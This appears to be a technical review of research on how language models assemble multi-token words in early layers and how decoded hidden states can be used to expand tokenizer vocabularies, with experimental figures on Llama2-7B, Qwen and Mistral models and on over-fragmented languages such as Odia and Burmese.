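Words split into more tokens take more layers to assemble because the middle tokens help pass information along. Copying the hidden state at the last token closed 80% of the gap by layer 2 for two-token splits, layer 5 for three-token splits and layer 6 for six-token splits. Disrupting all the middle tokens of five-token splits lowered canonicity at the last token by up to 21%.

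The depth also varied across twelve models, depending mainly on positional encoding, the method a model uses to track token order. The table gives the first layer at which copying the last token's hidden state closed 80% of the gap.

| Positional encoding | Models | Two tokens | Four tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary (RoPE) | GPT-J, Pythia, Llama 2, Gemma 2 | 1–3 | 5–6 |
| ALiBi | BLOOM | 5 | 17 |
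| Learned absolute | GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT | 5–10 | 11–17 |

RoPE and ALiBi build the distance between two tokens into the attention calculation. Learned absolute encoding adds a separate vector for each position in the text, so the model has to compute which token comes just before another. Busigin and Pinter suspect that this takes several layers, but they haven't tested this. Model size doesn't explain the pattern, since the smallest Pythia model they tested finished two-token words by layer 3, while the much larger OPT-6.7B didn't finish until layer 10. GPT-J and GPT-Neo, which have the same tokenizer and training data but different encodings, reached the threshold at layers 1 and 5 respectively.

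Kamoda and colleagues' analysis of weights suggested that GPT-2 can start joining fragments in layer 0. In real text, the head best at matching fragments attended mostly to the nearest tokens, but attending to the right tokens is only a first step toward assembling the word. In the larger GPT-2 models that Busigin and Pinter tested, copying the hidden state after layer 1 closed only 2% of the gap. GPT-2 may therefore start early but need several more layers to finish, which would make the two results compatible.

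### How this changes the earlier picture

Elhage's group had found early neurons that fire on the last token of a word, and the newer experiments confirm that early FFNs matter at that token. They extend the finding to ordinary models and thousands of words, and show its effects by intervention. But the interventions removed or copied entire FFN outputs, so they don't show that a neuron firing on "Trend|ing" supplies "Trending". The experiments also didn't test the neurons that distinguish German "die" from the English word, or the late neurons that turn words back into tokens.

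Gurnee and colleagues found that several neurons can jointly identify a phrase even though each also responds to other phrases, which is consistent with a soft lexicon. Whether word fragments work the same way is untested because none of these studies broke down the FFN outputs by neuron. The erasure results suggest that models treat names such as "Star Wars" much like split words, but the FFN and attention interventions didn't cover compounds.

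The evidence is mixed for the four stages that Lad and colleagues proposed. Early attention does gather fragments, as they inferred. But the damage from deleting layer 0 probably has little to do with joining them. In Llama2-7B, no component of layer 0 carried information from the first token to the second in the patching tests, yet zeroing that layer's FFN did about as much harm as zeroing layer 1's. This supports their description of the first layer as an extension of the embedding. The stages also overlap considerably, since split words are easiest to read at layer 15, almost halfway through the model, where feature engineering should be well under way.

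### Reading features in early layers

Researchers studying what an early layer represents should read multi-token words at their last token. A feature that fires on "ing" in "eat|ing" may respond to the word, the suffix or both, and checking whether it also fires on "ing" in other words helps to distinguish these cases. Earlier tokens can also be informative, since they may represent a longer fragment, such as "Lay", and Feucht and colleagues note that a model may recognise the Eiffel Tower from "The E|iff" alone. The last token can mislead if the model didn't combine the tokens into a word, as with "advance|d". The classifier at layer 2 is one way to detect such failures in Llama2-7B.

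A neuron that fires every time a word appears may also fire on unrelated text, so it doesn't necessarily represent that word alone. Checking its weaker activations as well as its strongest ones helps reveal this. When several neurons are needed to identify a word, each may respond to many unrelated words, or each may represent one meaningful part. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of a living female soccer player, whom a model could represent with separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". Similarly, "eating" might combine a neuron for "eat" with one for the suffix.

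Layer numbers don't carry over from one architecture to another. At layer 3, Llama2-7B has largely assembled a two-token word, but GPT-2 XL has not. In Pythia, the FFN in layer 0 can't respond to neighbouring tokens. Relative depth doesn't carry over either, since GPT-J reaches the 80% threshold at layer 1 of 28 and OPT-6.7B at layer 10 of 32. It is safest to run the patching test on the model being studied, using words with the same number of tokens as the words of interest.

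## Words outside the vocabulary and the design of tokenizers

The logit lens can identify only words that have their own input embedding, so it cannot identify multi-token words such as "unhappiness". Yet these words matter most for the claim that a model's lexicon is larger than its tokenizer's vocabulary.

### Repeating a word from a single vector

To test multi-token words, Kaplan and colleagues used Patchscopes (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024). They first run the model on a text containing the word and save the hidden state at the word's last token after a chosen layer. They then run the model on a second prompt, "Repeat this word twice: 1) X 2)", with the saved vector in place of X's input embedding. If the model continues with "un", "h" and "appiness", the vector must have carried enough information to identify the word, because nothing else in the prompt reveals it.

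Kaplan and colleagues took hidden states for multi-token words from WikiText-103 at every layer of Llama2-7B and fed them back to the model as input to test whether it could repeat the words. Although the model had never received a hidden state as input during training, it repeated 64% of the words correctly from layers 5–7 and 77.4% from at least one layer. Llama3-8B and Yi-6B repeated more of the words.

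A correct repetition doesn't prove that the hidden state already represented the whole word. Ghandeharioun and colleagues caution that the layers after the insertion can add information. In this test the vector enters at the bottom of the model and passes through all 32 layers, so the second run could finish assembling the word. That may be why Patchscopes works best at layers 5–7, whereas the logit lens works best on split words around layer 15.

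The hidden state might also preserve the separate fragments, which the model could then copy without treating them as a word. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from hidden states. On three of six factual tasks, a model that saw only the reconstructed text answered about as well as Patchscopes did. Nonwords would be a useful control, since a model that repeated "quadruropic" as readily as a real word would probably be copying. Feucht's group observed individual tokens fading, which makes pure copying less likely but doesn't rule it out.

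### Words that no layer decodes

Kaplan's group suggests that the 22.6% of words the model failed on might be missing from its inner lexicon. But a model can also fail this test on a word it knows, because it has to follow the prompt and produce every token in the right order. The more tokens a word has, the more chances there are for a mistake.

Mehta and colleagues found signs of this second problem in Qwen3.5 models. The 4-billion-parameter version decoded fewer words than the 2-billion version, although it did better on ordinary tasks. The researchers examined 40 words each in Gujarati and Odia. Only the smaller model had decoded half of these words, and only the larger model had decoded the other half. About 90% of the smaller model's outputs followed the repetition format, compared with 65% of the larger model's. The larger model often produced free text instead, or the kind of "thinking"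 that precedes an answer in reasoning models. This may explain why it decoded fewer words overall, but not which words it failed to decode, because such text was about as common for the words it did decode.

Asking a model to define a word tests more directly whether it has learned the word. In *Token Distillation*, Dobler, Elliott and de Melo (2025) had eight models define biomedical words that their tokenizers split, and another model judged 95.8% of the definitions correct. In Llama2-7B, Kaplan's group could decode only about 5,400 of 9,500 words from biomedical abstracts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the models and words differ and Dobler and colleagues chose words that were frequent in their benchmarks. Still, the size of the gap suggests that the Patchscopes prompt fails to recover many words that models have learned, so "never decoded" shouldn't be read as "not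 learned".

### Turning hidden states into new tokens

If one vector can represent "unhappiness", the model could process the word as one token instead of three. Kaplan and colleagues developed a method for adding such words to a trained model's vocabulary. Each new token needs an input embedding so the model can process it and an output embedding so the model can generate it.

The researchers first look for a suitable hidden state by applying Patchscopes to the word's last token at every layer. They keep the vector from the earliest layer, ℓ, that decodes to the full word, and leave out any word that no layer decodes.

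This vector comes from inside the model, and it has to be moved into the spaces that the two kinds of embedding occupy. The researchers work out how to do this from tokens already in the vocabulary, for which they have both a hidden state and an embedding. They feed each token *t* to the model alone, record its hidden state h_ℓ(t), and look for the matrix *T* that brings these hidden states closest to the input embeddings e_t:

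T_E = argmin_T Σ_t ‖T h_ℓ(t) − e_t‖², subject to TᵀT = I.

This is an orthogonal Procrustes problem. The condition TᵀT = I allows only rotations and reflections, which preserve vectors' lengths and the angles between them. The map therefore can't distort the space to fit the existing tokens, and words with similar hidden states get similar embeddings. A second map, T_U, does the same for output embeddings. The researchers also rescale the vectors, because hidden states and embeddings differ in size.

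The maps give a first estimate of the two embeddings, ê and û, which the last step refines:

e = ê + W_E ê,  u = û + W_U û.

The matrices W_E and W_U start at zero, and the researchers train them to improve next-token prediction while every other weight stays fixed. All new words share the same two matrices. The paper reports training on 20 million tokens, but the 10,000 sequences of 512 tokens in its footnote total only about 5 million. Training takes up to 30 minutes on one GPU.

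Kaplan's group calls the method "finetuning-free", but only the model's core weights are frozen. The method still trains two refinement matrices, which in Llama2-7B have 4,096 × 4,096 entries each, or about 34 million parameters in total.

### Accuracy and savings

The group tested the method on English Wikipedia, biomedical abstracts from PubMed and Arabic Wikipedia. As a baseline, they initialized each new token's embedding to the average of its fragments' embeddings instead of using a decoded hidden state. The table shows how often Llama2-7B's top prediction was correct.

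| Text | What counts as correct | Original model | Average of fragments | Decoded hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 | New token | – | 7.1% | 17.1% |
| | New token or old first fragment | 32.2% | 17.8% | 28.4% |
| | All words | 52.2% | 47.3% | 51.9% |
| PubMed | New token | – | 12.3% | 18.0% |
| | New token or old first fragment | 28.0% | 17.1% | 25.9% |
| | All words | 51.7% | 47.9% | 51.1% |
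| Arabic | New token | – | 11.7% | 40.2% |
| | New token or old first fragment | 41.3% | 11.9% | 41.4% |
| | All words | 53.5% | 21.1% | 53.2% |

Decoded hidden states are clearly the better starting point, above all in Arabic, where averaging ruins the model's predictions. This is further evidence that the hidden states contain information about the word that its fragments' embeddings lack. But overall accuracy falls by 0.3 to 0.6 points on all three datasets, whereas the paper's introduction says that performance "even slightly improves".

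The expanded vocabulary reduces the number of tokens by 10.5% in WikiText-103, 13.5% in PubMed and 14.5% in Arabic. The researchers tried only words that occurred at least 1, 5 and 50 times in the respective test sets, so the savings on new text would probably be smaller. The comparison with averaging is still fair in this respect, because both versions received the same words.

These savings apply to text the model reads. When it writes, it may still produce a word in fragments. On WikiText-103, 11.3 of the 28.4 points in the second row come from predicting the old first fragment instead of the new token. For Arabic, this accounts for only 1.2 points.

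Whether expanding the vocabulary is worthwhile depends on which words it adds. Expansion shortens an Arabic text of 1,000 tokens to 855, which reduces the number of token pairs that attention compares by about 27%. In Llama2-7B, each new word needs an input embedding and an output embedding of 4,096 numbers each, so 10,000 words add about 82 million parameters, or 1.2% of the model. The input embeddings take up memory but need almost no computation. The output embeddings need more computation because the model uses all of them each time it generates a token.

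Adding common words to the vocabulary saves far more tokens per added parameter than adding rare ones. The group added about 10,100 words for WikiText-103 but only 700 of the 4,400 they tried for Arabic. The 700 Arabic words need fewer than 6 million parameters, yet they save a larger share of tokens than the WikiText-103 words do.

### Languages that tokenizers break up most

The method should help most in languages that tokenizers split into many small pieces, a problem known as over-fragmentation. Mehta and colleagues measured it with a set of sentences translated into many languages:

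token ratio = tokens in the language / tokens in English.

With the tokenizer of Qwen3-30B-A3B, the ratio is 1.4 for Vietnamese, 4.5 for Hindi and 9.8 for Odia, although the translations have similar numbers of characters. People who write in Odia may therefore pay several times as much for the same request and wait longer for the answer. Script predicts the ratio better than the amount of available text does. Hindi, a high-resource language, has a higher ratio than many low-resource languages in Latin script.

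Mehta and colleagues tested the Kaplan method on 14 languages, expanding the vocabulary for one language at a time. They trained the new tokens' embeddings directly and kept the rest of the model frozen. In several languages with non-Latin scripts, initializing the embeddings from decoded hidden states gave scores about 20 points higher than the baseline methods. Averaging the fragments worked best for languages in Latin script. Decoded hidden states also worked poorly in languages that Qwen3 doesn't officially support, presumably because the model represents their words less well.

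The researchers also compared two ways of choosing which tokens to add. The usual way is to continue byte-pair encoding on text in the new language, which adds the most frequent sequences whether or not the model recognises them. For the same number of additions, this method saved more tokens but sometimes lowered scores by as much as 60 points. Choosing words the model could decode balanced savings and accuracy better, even when both sets of tokens started from averaged embeddings. So decoding is useful for selecting words as well as initialising them.

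Adding whole words to the vocabulary saves a limited number of tokens, because the method can add only words that occur in the sample text, and many of those are too rare to shorten other texts noticeably. FragMend, an extension by Mehta's group, also adds the longer fragments that models build while assembling a word, such as "Lay" in "Layla". The group calls this building of fragments subword detokenization. From only 1,000 sequences of text, FragMend finds two to three times as many items as the whole-word method, and in low-resource languages such as Burmese it saves up to three times as many tokens.

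The same fragment occurs in many words and has a different hidden state in each, so FragMend uses the state that the model decodes at the earliest layer and prefers a standalone word where one exists. Adding fragments to the vocabulary can also disrupt existing splits, because the tokenizer matches new items before it applies the old rules. If "elop" is added, "deve|lop|ment" may become "de|v|elop|ment", which has four tokens instead of three. Excluding items under three characters reduced this problem and raised reading-comprehension scores by up to 15 points.

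Mehta and colleagues describe FragMend's loss of accuracy as minor. On a topic-classification test that is mostly true, with Gujarati going from 82.8 to 83.9 and Odia from 86.0 to 78.5. Their results on Belebele, a reading-comprehension test, are much less favourable:

| Language | Token ratio | Original model | Whole words added | FragMend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 1.4 | 90.6 | 89.7 | 89.9 |
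| Hindi | 4.5 | 80.9 | 72.9 | 70.8 |
| Gujarati | 6.8 | 79.6 | 75.0 | 68.9 |
| Burmese | 9.0 | 76.0 | 72.8 | 61.6 |
| Odia | 9.8 | 81.9 | 73.0 | 63.0 |

The losses are largest in the languages that could gain the most. Recognising a text's topic may take only a few familiar words, while answering questions about a passage requires more precise representations of many words.

The savings are also smaller when the model generates text. In a translation test, FragMend's vocabulary could have shortened the Hindi output by 37.6%, but the model used the new tokens too rarely, so the output was only 12.4% shorter. The average time per translation still fell from 9.3 to 7.9 seconds.

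### When more training is available

Dobler and colleagues also use the model's internal representation of a word, but they don't need to decode it. Their method, Token Distillation, runs the model on a short text containing "pal|at|able" and records the hidden states at the tokens that follow the word. It then adjusts the embedding of a new token, "palatable", until the model produces nearly the same hidden states after it. Formally, it looks for the embedding *e* that minimises the average of

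‖h_e(j) − h_split(j)‖²

over the later positions *j*. Up to 25 short texts per word are enough, and one GPU can process 2,500 words in under ten minutes. Matching hidden states after only about four layers already works well, as one would expect if early layers assemble the word.

This approach doesn't exclude words that Patchscopes fails to decode. When models had to define new biomedical tokens, they were right 18.6% of the time with averaged embeddings and up to 83.3% with distilled ones. However, distillation produces only input embeddings, so the model needs a separate method to generate the new tokens.

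Further training narrows the difference between ways of initializing new embeddings. Dobler and colleagues added 1,000 Arabic tokens to Mistral-7B, which reduced token counts by 36%. The model initially scored 44.2% on Arabic tests with distilled embeddings and 36.2% with averaged ones. After the group trained the embeddings and the first and last layers, the scores rose to 47.5% and 45.4%. With the original tokenizer and the same training, the model scored 46.9%.

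The simple approach may work with enough training. Smith, Dakhran and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs*, describe how Liquid AI expanded the vocabulary of an 8-billion-parameter model from 65,000 to 128,000 tokens. They chose the new tokens by continuing byte-pair encoding and initialised them by averaging, the combination that did badly in Mehta's tests. But they then trained the new embeddings on 600 billion tokens and the whole model on another 400 billion, and the model matched or exceeded its earlier overall performance. Hindi text now takes 2.4 times fewer tokens and Thai 4.0 times fewer.

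The Liquid AI model is meant to run on users' own devices, where vocabulary size matters more. The device must read the whole output matrix from memory for each token it generates, and that matrix makes up a larger share of a small model. Smith and colleagues still estimate that the model generates Hindi, Vietnamese and Thai 2.2 to 3.7 times faster per character, because it needs enough fewer tokens to make up for the extra time each one takes.

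The inner lexicon is therefore most useful to developers who can't train a model extensively. For a supported language in a non-Latin script, they can add common words that the model already decodes and initialize their embeddings from its hidden states. Adding fragments saves more tokens, but the Belebele results are a reason to test comprehension before adding many. For languages in Latin script, the savings are smaller and averaging works well enough. An unsupported language probably needs more training whatever the starting point. These experiments don't show which vocabulary a new model should have, because a model trained with different tokens might develop a different inner lexicon.

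### Detokenization as a measure of tokenizer quality

Busigin and Pinter propose using early hidden states to evaluate tokenizers. Their classifier for splits is a linear probe. They take the splits with the highest and lowest canonicity, average the hidden states of each group at an early layer, and compute the direction from one average to the other:

d = (μ_success − μ_failure) / ‖μ_success − μ_failure‖.

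The further a new split's hidden state lies along *d*, the more likely the model is to recover the word. Across twelve models, the probe's AUROC ranges from 0.76 to 0.94 for isolated words and from 0.86 to 0.99 for words in sentences, with Llama2-7B at or near the top of both ranges. A direction learned from isolated words also works on unseen words in sentences, with an AUROC of 0.91 in Llama2-7B.

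Developers usually compare tokenizers by training models with them and testing the results, which makes it hard to separate the tokenizer's effect from the model's. Busigin and Pinter suggest that the probe avoids this problem, and it could flag a bad split before the model writes anything. But the probe reads one model's hidden states, so a low score could reflect a weak model as easily as a poor split. A trained model also accepts only tokens from its own vocabulary, so the probe can compare "ad|vanced" with "advance|d" in Llama2-7B, but comparing two vocabularies would still require a model trained with each.

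The reported accuracy is also for an easier task than evaluating a tokenizer. Busigin and Pinter left out the middle 60% of splits, where success and failure are hardest to tell apart, and tested only words that have a single-token form. A tokenizer would normally leave those words whole, so the probe remains untested on the words that tokenizers actually split. A next step would be to compare its scores on such words with the model's ability to define them.
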